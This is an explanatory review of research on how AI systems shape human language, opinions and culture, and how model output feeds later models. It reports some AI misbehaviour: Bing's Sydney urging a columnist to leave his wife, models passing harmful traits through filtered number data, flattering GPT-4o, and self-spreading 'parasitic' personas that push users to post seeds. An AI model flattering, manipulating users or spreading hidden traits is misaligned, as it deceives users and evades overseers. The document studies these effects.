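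Some machine text reaches people through institutions they already listen to. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates that, by late 2024, language models had helped write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. A journalist who quotes such a release passes its wording on to readers who may never use a chatbot.

### ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

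In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for adoption in speech because people can paste a chatbot's words into an essay without learning them, but have to come up with their own words in conversation. The latest version of the study covers 737,083 hours of English-language podcasts from 2017 to April 2026. The researchers kept only episodes that had people taking turns speaking and that an audio classifier rated as unscripted.

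To find ChatGPT's favourite words, they had it edit human-written scientific abstracts and compared the word counts before and after. "Delve" came out on top. But words rise and fall for many reasons, so a rise in "delve" after ChatGPT's release would not prove much. The researchers needed to estimate how often podcasters would have said it if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids:

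expected use in month t = v₁y₁(t) + v₂y₂(t) + … + vₙyₙ(t)

Here y₁(t) is the share of episodes in month t that contain the first of these other words, and so on. The weights v₁ to vₙ are zero or positive and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the mix followed the use of "delve" as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release. Any gap afterwards is the estimated effect of the release. If a word is predicted to appear in 50 of every 10,000 episodes and appears in 72, the estimated effect is a 44% increase.

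"Delve" became more common in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with an interval of 22 to 63% for the increase. It rose by about 30% in business and education podcasts, though that estimate is less certain, and showed no clear rise in sports podcasts or in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly declined.

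Yakura and colleagues tested whether the words ChatGPT uses unusually often were already becoming more common before its release. They repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the real release date and found no rise in those words. Changes in what people talk about could also make a word more common. "Pandemic" surged in 2020, and "prompt" became more common once people had chatbots to prompt, but "meticulous" and "boast" have no such link to current events.

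Scripts are harder to rule out because the audio classifier was right only about 90% of the time. Some hosts in the sample may have been reading questions that ChatGPT wrote. The study also cannot separate people who learned "delve" from a chatbot from those who picked it up from another person. ChatGPT would still have influenced the second group, but indirectly.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar pattern in 22 million words from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became more common after 2022, while their synonyms did not. They left open whether AI was the cause, and comparing two periods can't show whether it was.

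An experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives more direct evidence that people pick up words from chatbots. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people typed messages to a chatbot that was secretly set to use only one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people, so a chatbot may influence word choice no more than a person does, except that it talks to more people.

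Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in the general sample. By then the press and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may have avoided it to sound authentic. OpenAI's newer models had also begun to use it less, so people were meeting it less often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained more common.

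### Writing assistants and opinions

Writing assistants can suggest opinions as well as words like "delve". In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested whether such suggestions change people's attitudes, with 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. As some of them typed, a language model offered phrases of about 24 words that favoured such tests, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Others wrote without help or read a list of the model's arguments before they began.

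Afterwards, people who had used the biased assistant held opinions almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions moved towards that position. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so information alone doesn't explain the assistant's influence. People may have inferred their opinion from what they had just written, or adjusted it to match their essay. The suggestions may also have kept one side's arguments fresh in their minds.

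The second experiment covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking, and measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but Mor Naaman, a senior member of the team, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

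Warnings can work in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified tissue samples with advice from an AI system that made a consistent mistake. People in such studies tend to repeat the mistake after the advice stops, but a warning reduced this tendency. A likely reason is that participants could check the advice against the sample, while someone writing about the death penalty has nothing similar to check a suggestion against.

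The writing assistant had a much larger effect than the covert chatbot in the previous section, perhaps largely because everyone in these experiments had to write an essay about the issue, while the chatbot's users rarely discussed it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured opinions soon after the essay, so the shift may have faded within days. They had instructed the assistant to take sides, whereas an ordinary assistant could lean less strongly, or in different directions on different topics.

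### Does AI help make people's work more alike?

An assistant that takes no side can still affect a culture by giving everyone the same suggestions. Suppose each student in a class picks one of 20 story plots at random. Any two students then have a 5% chance of choosing the same plot. If a chatbot suggests one of those plots to everyone, and 40% of the students take it while the rest still pick at random, the chance rises to about 20%. Each student who took the suggestion may still have ended up with a better plot than she would have thought of herself.

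According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), an experiment by Doshi and Hauser found that readers judged stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but the stories were also more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because the model proposed similar ones to different people. It also cites a 2025 analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. GPT-4 wrote its essays itself, so the comparison is not evidence about students who get AI help with their own.

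AI help can also make writing from different cultures more alike. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. If assistants give everyone's writing the same style, people lose some of the contrast with other ways of living that helps them notice when their own norms change.

The evidence is less clear on whether style or content converges more. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models left the core content intact but made the writing more uniform and less complex. Dolezal and colleagues found that texts on the web became more alike in meaning, with no clear change in style. The measures differ, and so does the task, because a model that revises a draft starts with content a person chose, while one that writes a web page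 from scratch also supplies much of the content.

Convergence is not inevitable either. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles might expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one general assistant, though they could also distract them. In the class example, if the same 40% of students took suggestions but the suggestions were spread evenly over all 20 plots, the chance of a match would stay at 5%.

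### From words to values

The podcast study shows that people absorb a model's habits without noticing, but it doesn't show that they would absorb its values as easily. A podcaster can say "delve" instead of "explore" without changing her beliefs or losing anything, so she has little reason to resist. She has more reason to resist a new view of what she owes her parents, because it would conflict with her other beliefs and might upset people she loves.

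Liapis and Panagopoulos rank changes in language by depth. Changes in words are the shallowest, followed by changes in stock phrases, then in how people frame an issue, and finally in the distinctions they draw and the conclusions they think follow. The deeper changes matter more and are harder to detect. For example, if people start calling a broken promise "a boundary" rather than "a betrayal", they may also come to think that nobody needs to apologise. Researchers could detect the new label by counting words, but they would have to ask people about apologies to learn whether the norm had changed.

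A common phrase becomes a norm only when people treat departures from it as mistakes, as when an editor corrects them or a school marks them down. Institutions can therefore make machine wording last unusually long. A sentence that an employee accepts from an assistant may disappear with the email, but it could last for years in a company template. With "delve", a norm seems to have emerged against using the word.

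The podcast data show only a change in vocabulary, though across a large population and over several years. The autocomplete experiments found changes in political opinion, but over a short period and with an assistant built to be biased. Neither shows whether ordinary AI assistants change a large population's values over several years.

### When is a change due to machines?

Liapis and Panagopoulos define the machine-attributable part of a change as the difference between what people now say and what they would have said if nobody had taken up any machine text. Suppose the share of cheerful emails in an office rises from 30% to 50% after the company installs a writing assistant. In similar offices without one, the share rises from 30% to 42%. The assistant then accounts for about 8 of the 20 percentage points, and the share would have risen by the other 12 anyway.

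This conclusion is safe only if the assistant's drafts are more cheerful than what staff would write alone, staff accept those drafts or begin to write like them, and the new tone persists. The rise should also begin after the assistant is introduced and be steepest among those who use it most, though heavy users may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Random assignment deals with that problem, as in the experiment with "mug" and "cup".

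A machine can also have an effect by keeping a habit from changing. Suppose people in similar offices stop sending late-night messages, but people in one office continue because an assistant drafts the messages in seconds. A survey of that office alone would miss the effect because it would show no change.

Such comparisons are becoming harder to make. For about 18 months after November 2022, millions of people used one dominant model with an unusual vocabulary and a known release date, so Yakura and colleagues could trace its words. People now use many models, whose style changes with each version. In the web pages that Bestvater and colleagues analysed, the rate of typical AI words hardly rose between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, while the rate of em dashes doubled. It is also increasingly difficult to find an office, school or podcast where nobody uses these models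 or learns from people who do.

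## When machine output feeds later machines

A page someone wrote with a chatbot's help can later become training text for another chatbot. Developers also train models on users' conversations and ratings, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) read what other agents write. Each route can form a loop, in which a machine-produced variant of an idea returns to machines and spreads again. Such loops could let ideas spread mainly among AI systems, as Kulveit fears, so it matters whether any idea has lasted in a loop without people copying it.

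### Models trained on earlier models' text

The simplest loop starts when a company trains a model on web pages. People use the model to write new pages, a crawler copies those pages into an archive, and developers train the next model on the archive. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive, contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. Their estimate is more than double the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found in July, even though it includes non-English pages, which contain AI text less often. It may be higher partly because it corrects for AI text that detectors miss. AI text was less common on the most heavily linked sites (11.6%) than on the least linked (27.5%), so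 developers who favour well-known sites would collect less of it.

Even a perfect learner can lose rare variants in this loop. Suppose a model learns from 100 soup recipes, two of which include coffee. It learns the share exactly, so each recipe it writes has a 2% chance of including coffee. It then writes 100 recipes to train the next model. The chance that none of them includes coffee is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

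If coffee vanishes from the recipes, the next model is trained on no soups with coffee and cannot bring it back. If coffee survives, it runs a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has vanished is about 50% after five rounds and about 70% after ten. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that a variant with a share of q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q, or 98% here. In the other 2% of cases, every recipe ends up with coffee. This is the same cultural drift that changed the share of harsh stories in a village of ten people.

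Drift is very slow when samples are large. If 200 of 10,000 recipes contain coffee, the chance of losing coffee in one round is practically zero. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that with as much text as people have published, developers could train trillions of models before noticing a total collapse of this kind. But real models learn imperfectly, and their operators often set them to favour likely words. If each model wrote coffee recipes only three-quarters as often as they appeared in its training data, their share would fall from 2% to about 0.1% in ten rounds, however large the sample.

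Shumailov and colleagues called the resulting decline "model collapse". They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate continuations of the passages, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some text it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each round's training data, performance declined only slightly.

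The most severe version of the result assumes that each model's output replaces all earlier text, but old pages mostly remain on the web. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases by training small models from scratch on simple children's stories. When new stories replaced old ones, errors grew with each round, and one model eventually wrote "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up". When the researchers kept the original stories and added each model's output to them, errors stayed level or fell.

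They explain the difference with a simple linear model. Let E be the squared error that one round of noisy data causes.

error after n rounds, replacing data = nE

error after n rounds, keeping all data ≤ E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If developers keep the data from every round, the batch from round i is only one of i batches in the training set. Its noise therefore has 1/i of the influence it would have alone, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. After ten rounds, the error is 10E if each batch replaces the last, but at most about 1.55E if developers keep them all. In the second case, it never exceeds about 1.64E, however many rounds follow.

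Even with the original data kept, later models in a similar experiment with pictures of faces no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories, though they still varied features such as gender. The children's stories are also an odd stand-in for human writing, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.

Some theorists are less reassured. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that machine-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, even if it makes up only 0.1% of that set. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that keeping old data only delays the decline. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "collapse", for which Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 publications. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled in five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment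 called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that collapse can be avoided. A model trained on a mix of human and machine-made data can be worse than one trained on the same amount of human data and still be no worse than its predecessor.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that models are unlikely to become useless but will lose some rare material, though nobody knows how much or how quickly. For a culture, losing rare material may matter more than models becoming useless, because the ways of living a society might want to return to are often rare.

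Newer experiments use several models at once. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen small models. After each round, they pooled everything the models wrote, shuffled it and shared it out as training text. A single model did best for the first two or three rounds, but four models did best over ten rounds, presumably because models trained on different texts make different mistakes. Having more models helped more than adding 10% of the original text to each round. Hodel and West measured only how well the models predicted Wikipedia, so the result is little evidence of whether a variety of models would preserve a variety of opinions.

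In these laboratory loops, errors persist without people copying them, because software writes the text, passes it on and learns from it. On the web, people still choose what to publish, and developers choose what to train on. None of these studies traces a lasting loss in a commercial chatbot to the output of earlier models.

### The lock-in hypothesis

People and models can also learn from each other. A chatbot gives its users an answer, some of them adopt it, and their later messages and ratings help train the next version. That version then repeats the answer with more apparent support. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually entrench false beliefs in a population so firmly that contrary evidence can hardly shift them.

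In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and reports a belief to an AI adviser, which combines all the reports and sends back the result. The people treat this as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The group locks in to a false belief if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

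Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the left side is 1.21. The influence of an early opinion then grows by 21% each time it passes through the AI and back, reaching about 45 times its original strength after 20 rounds. New measurements arrive too slowly to correct it. If both weights are 0.09, the left side is 0.81. The opinion's influence then shrinks to about 1.5% of its original strength after 20 rounds, and the group converges on the truth.

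The proof shows that a group above the threshold will miss the exact truth, but it doesn't show by how much. In this version of the model, people never talk to each other and never realise that the AI is repeating their own views. The condition is hard to apply to a chatbot with a billion users, where it would hold even if the product of the two weights were just over one in a billion. Qiu and colleagues reply that people give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. This is reasonable, but the real weights remain unknown.

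They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with different views on four political and social topics. Another copy played an authority that read and summarised everyone's beliefs. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people converged on a view near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about humans, because every participant was the same model, and a fixed model that keeps rewriting text tends to settle on a common form anyway.

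The real-world test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on a free website over about a year. Software extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. People's messages counted as diverse if randomly chosen pairs of concepts lay far apart on the tree. Qiu and colleagues focused on moral, political and religious concepts.

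The diversity of these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers then tested whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test, though some other measures gave mixed results. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

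Slow shifts in who uses a chatbot do not easily explain a sudden change of trend, but a new version can also be better at different tasks and so prompt different requests. People can also ask about fewer subjects without holding fewer beliefs. Qiu and colleagues also assume, without showing it, that each new version had learned from users influenced by the previous one. They call their findings "early-stage evidence" and say they are not sure why diversity dropped. Lock-in is therefore a coherent hypothesis with some suggestive data, but nobody has traced a belief from a model to its users and back into a later model.

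### Glue on pizza and the return of Sydney

Individual cases are easier to trace. In May 2024, Google's AI-written search summaries advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. The source was an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. News sites reported the error, and Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, baked such a pizza and ate some. In June, The Verge reported that Google's summaries were again recommending an eighth of a cup to people who asked how much glue to use, and were now citing Notopoulos's article, a more respectable source than the Reddit joke. The software looks up web pages when it answers, so coverage of the error could enter its answers without retraining.

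A chatbot's personality can reappear in later models in a similar way. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes used its internal code name, Sydney, declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft restricted the chatbot within days, but the transcript and many articles about it stayed online. In August 2024, Roose reported that Meta's Llama 3 had answered a question about him with a rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose". The most likely explanation is that Llama 3's training text included accounts of the Sydney affair, although one answer is not enough to prove it.

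Both variants outlasted the software that had made them famous, but only because people wrote about them. Journalists had good reason to report that a search engine was recommending glue, and a reader would understand the article as a warning, but the software that retrieved it did not reliably distinguish a warning from a recommendation.

### Conventions among AI agents

When AI agents read each other's messages, variants can pass between them without a person involved. To test this, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a version of Centola and colleagues' naming game in 2025, choosing names from a list. Each model could see only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. Some names won more often than others even when individual models had shown no initial preference for them. As with people, a large enough minority that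 always used a different name overturned the convention, but the size needed varied widely with the model and the names.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a setting closer to real norms. Their agents harvest a shared resource that grows back slowly and collapses if they take too much. Nobody tells them how their choices affect their earnings, but they can see how others are doing and can pay to punish someone. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a rule in plain language, all vote, and the winning rule applies in the next round. Groups built from different models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation.

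Conventions in these experiments lasted from round to round without human copying, but they relied on the researchers' software and could not continue once the experiments ended. The software repeated the winning rule to every agent in the harvesting game and gave each agent a record of its recent encounters in the naming game.

### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*). They instructed one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "teacher", to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They used software to discard every answer that contained anything but numbers and punctuation, then trained another copy, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student went from naming the owl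 as its favourite animal 12% of the time to more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

Harmful traits also passed to student models. The researchers trained a larger model, GPT-4.1, to write insecure computer code, which also made it give hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They then used it to generate numbers and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Control students did so less than 1% of the time.

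The preference passes between the two models because they start from the same internal settings. The adjustments that make the first model favour owls also slightly change which numbers it writes. Training the second model to write those numbers makes some of the same adjustments, so it moves towards favouring owls too. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for a single small training step. Their experiments fit the explanation, because traits generally did not pass between models with different starting points. Showing a model the numbers in a conversation, without training it on them, also had no effect. However, Aden-Ali and colleagues later found that ordinary language can carry a trait between different kinds of model.

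The effect is real but does not appear reliably. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* and extended it to politicians, actors and chess moves. One model, Qwen, named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, and in 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. Another, Ministral, hardly changed in any of the tests.

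Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA saves computation by training a small set of numbers added to a model and leaving the rest unchanged. In the open models they tested, hidden transmission disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead. It also usually weakened or vanished when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. They could not check how OpenAI had trained the models in the original study.

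In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long such a trait lasts. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on numbers generated by that model, and repeated this for ten generations, using each new model's numbers to train the next copy. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation, then by an average of about a tenth of its previous value each generation, reaching 21.1% by the tenth. The original Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

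When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standing instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a trace of the trait. Adding that trace to an untrained Qwen made it mention owls. A model could therefore pass a test of behaviour alone and still carry an unwanted trait.

This is the clearest evidence so far of a variant persisting among machines without human copying, because every generation after the first trained only on numbers its predecessor had written. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers ran every step, used LoRA throughout and started each generation from the same original model. They also picked two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' answers passed the filter. In another line, the teacher answered mostly in words, so hardly any of its output reached the student and the trait died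 out.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post and people watch, opened in January 2026. Within days the agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and threatening humanity. Many observers took this as a sign that machines were developing their own culture.

People played a large part in the activity on Moltbook. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's roughly 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate which agents people were directing. The software behind most agents activated them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posted in a steady rhythm, while instructions from its owner disrupted that rhythm. Li traced six stories that had spread widely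 outside the site, and none began with a clearly independent agent. Three came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human involvement, one came from an account with mixed timing, and two came from accounts with too few posts to judge.

Timing is an imperfect guide to whether an agent acts independently, because an agent with a steady rhythm may be following a personality its owner wrote, and an irregular one may have had a technical fault. Even posts about machine consciousness written without human direction would be poor evidence that agents learn from each other, because models trained on science fiction and Reddit could produce such posts separately. To establish that an idea spreads between agents, researchers would have to show a post to some agents, keep it from others, and see whether the first group took up the idea more often. Li's results do not rule out such spread,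 but they remove the best-known examples of it.

### Personas that users pass on

Some chatbot personalities have spread through their users instead. Adele Lopez described many cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong. In long conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, a chatbot would begin to speak as an awakened being with a name and a fondness for spirals and mystical language. Some users then posted "seeds", passages of text meant to bring out the same persona when pasted into another chatbot. Others published manifestos and transcripts, partly hoping that future models would be trained on them.

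In Price equation terms, a persona's fitness, w, depends here on how many users it leads to post a seed that other people try. A persona that produces flattery or pleas for help to survive could therefore spread better than one that only answers questions, even if nobody designed it to. Lopez's evidence comes from public posts, which show that this happens but not how common it is.

How much a seed transmits is also unclear. Two chatbots may produce similar mystical talk because the second has received detailed instructions from the first, or because both models tend toward it in long, admiring conversations. Comparing a real seed's effect with that of an equally mystical passage from another source would help separate these explanations. Either way, people do the copying at every step. If they stopped, the personas could still return through text already online, as Sydney apparently did,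 but nobody has shown that they can spread between chatbots on their own.

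## Can societies still resist norms they do not want?

Kulveit's fear of ideas that spread mainly among machines belongs to a longer argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. For culture, the argument runs as follows:

1. Culture has stayed roughly compatible with human welfare because ideas needed people to carry them. A practice that ruined its hosts eventually ran out of hosts.
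2. AI can take over the work that people have done in cultural evolution, which is to produce variants, spread them and select among them.
3. Selection then favours variants that machines handle easily or that exploit human weaknesses.
4. Culture changes faster than people can recognise new harms and learn to resist them.
5. Harmful norms can therefore last, and people can no longer steer their own culture.

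In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture thrives but stops mattering much. They compare this to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose traditional art and ties between tribes have benefited from modern tools while their influence on the surrounding society remains small. In the more extreme outcome, culture develops mainly between AI systems, and people either cannot follow it or become a resource in its conflicts.

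An idea that harms its carriers too much cannot survive, but *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* adds that this limit protects people only while ideas depend on them. A virus that lives mainly in one species can kill members of another without slowing its own spread. Kulveit reasons that an idea living mainly among AI systems could likewise be arbitrarily bad for people. He thinks the more likely danger is an idea that persuades people to put a lot of money and effort into spreading it through AI, and he does not expect a machine version of the Xhosa cattle-killing.

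In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) explains why people might not object. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting. But culture shapes what they want, so when it changes, they can feel as if they have changed their own minds. Sahoo uses "memetic capture" for the point at which AI has displaced people from making, choosing and contesting their culture and they can no longer recognise it.

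### Does culture still need people?

Ideas' need for human hosts gave people only weak protection from harmful norms. Foot-binding lasted for about a thousand years, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that this guardrail was "far from perfect". If it did little against moderate harms, people lose little protection from those harms when ideas no longer need human hosts. The loss would matter most for norms that kill or ruin nearly everyone who adopts them.

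AI now does part of the work of cultural evolution. Ranking algorithms choose much of what people see, and models help to write about a third of new websites. But outside the laboratory, every machine-made idea that lasted was copied partly by people. Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, offered a chance to see whether agents could sustain a culture among themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether its agents changed through contact with one another, as newcomers to a human group do. The average subject matter of the posts soon settled, but individual posts stayed varied. Agents hardly adjusted to feedback or to the agents they talked with. No agent stayed influential for long, and the agents had no shared memory of which ones had been.

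These results are evidence against the idea that a machine culture already exists, but they cover only the site's first weeks. Li and colleagues also treated Moltbook as having no human participants, although owners seem to have directed some of the best-known posts. Their instructions could have hidden real influence between agents. Agents with better memories might learn more from each other.

There is stronger evidence that selection exploits human weaknesses than that it favours what suits machines. Ranking for engagement promotes hostility towards political opponents, and training on user ratings can reward flattery. Language models do drop hedges and moral disgust when they retell a text, but nobody has found ideas spreading because they benefit AI systems. One reader of Kulveit's essay doubted that this would happen. The reader argued that the most successful ideas among language models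 should be those that models readily repeat, and that these need not help the models gain money or power. Such ideas could be too strange to attract people.

### When change outruns correction

Suppose 10% of a population follows a harmful norm and the odds of following it grow by 10% each round, as the odds of a harsh post did in the earlier ranking example. After 24 rounds, about 52% follow it. If a round takes a month and people need two years to recognise the harm and organise against it, nearly half the population still follows the older norm when the response begins.

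Now suppose that rounds come four times as often, while people still need two years. By the time they respond, 96 rounds have passed:

odds = (1/9) × 1.1⁹⁶ ≈ 1,046

Then 99.9% of people follow the harmful norm, so hardly anyone has a neighbour to learn the older one from.

This result depends most on the advantage staying constant. If the advantage starts at 10% but shrinks by a tenth of its value each round, the norm reaches 21% after 24 rounds and only 23% after 96. Each round may also have less effect when rounds are faster, because a person who sees four times as many posts may give each one a quarter of the attention. If that cuts the advantage to 2.5% per round, the norm reaches 54% after 96 rounds, almost the same as in the slow case. The sketch also leaves out people who would never adopt the norm, and it assumes that society responds no faster when culture changes faster.

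Some responses have been fast. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after finishing its release, and many podcasters seem to have dropped "delve" within two years of ChatGPT's arrival. But the flattery and the word were both easy to identify. Kulveit and colleagues point to problems that societies took many years to understand, such as spam, online radicalisation and addiction to social media. They call the wariness gained this way cultural "antibodies", and they expect convincing fake videos and artificial romantic partners to require new ones. How quickly AI can change a norm of conduct has not been measured, so the sketch shows only how speed could defeat correction.

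### The five abilities

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, looking for ones in which the AI might lead people away from their own beliefs and values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The AI might mislead her about which species live there, press her to rank economic needs above nature when she does not, or write her a letter to the council that misstates her position.

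The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Risks were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. The researchers could rarely see what users did next, so most of their figures are for potential harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in which users gave ratings could explain this.

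Users gave these riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so approval at the time is poor evidence that a conversation served someone's values. Some users did later regret sending messages the AI had drafted, and a recurring phrase was "it wasn't me". A norm that changed for everyone would be harder to notice, because nobody would get an odd reply from a friend. Warnings may not solve this, since they failed to protect people from a biased writing assistant.

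Feeds can make hostile views look more common than they are, and machine summaries can omit a dissenter's argument. But people often resist when they feel that someone is limiting their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, faults Kulveit and colleagues for modelling the processes that would make matters worse and neglecting those that would counteract them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In recent years, writers have gone on strike over AI, campaigners have held hunger strikes, and some people have tried to poison companies' training data.

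These examples make it unlikely that a society would stay passive, but nearly all of them concern jobs, danger or other losses that people could name. The Luddites knew which machine had cost them their wages. If apologies became rarer because chatbots kept telling people they were right, nobody would know when to protest. Jedlička also admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect.

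**Coordination.** The internet helps scattered objectors find one another, which should make it easier to organise joint pledges like those that helped end foot-binding. Personal AI assistants might also help by negotiating for their users. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* doubts that this would be enough, because a company can design its AI agents to share information and pursue one strategy, whereas citizens' assistants would each serve a different person's goals. The argument is plausible but has no data behind it. Citizens have always faced better-organised companies, so the important question is whether AI widens the gap.

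Kulveit and colleagues worry that the economy and the state would make coordination even harder. Firms that profit from replacing people with AI have reason to spend some of that profit on changing laws and attitudes, much as tobacco companies did for decades.

Much everyday enforcement of norms comes from friends' disapproval. Someone who has behaved badly can now get a second opinion from a chatbot that sides with her, and in experiments, people who did this became less willing to make amends. AI could also make enforcement easier, for example by detecting abuse in a forum whose volunteers are too tired to read every post. But easier enforcement can support any norm, good or bad. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government able to predict and stop protests could protect itself from the people it harms. If citizens ask the state to shield their culture from AI, the state gains power over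 what they may say to each other, and they become more dependent on its good behaviour.

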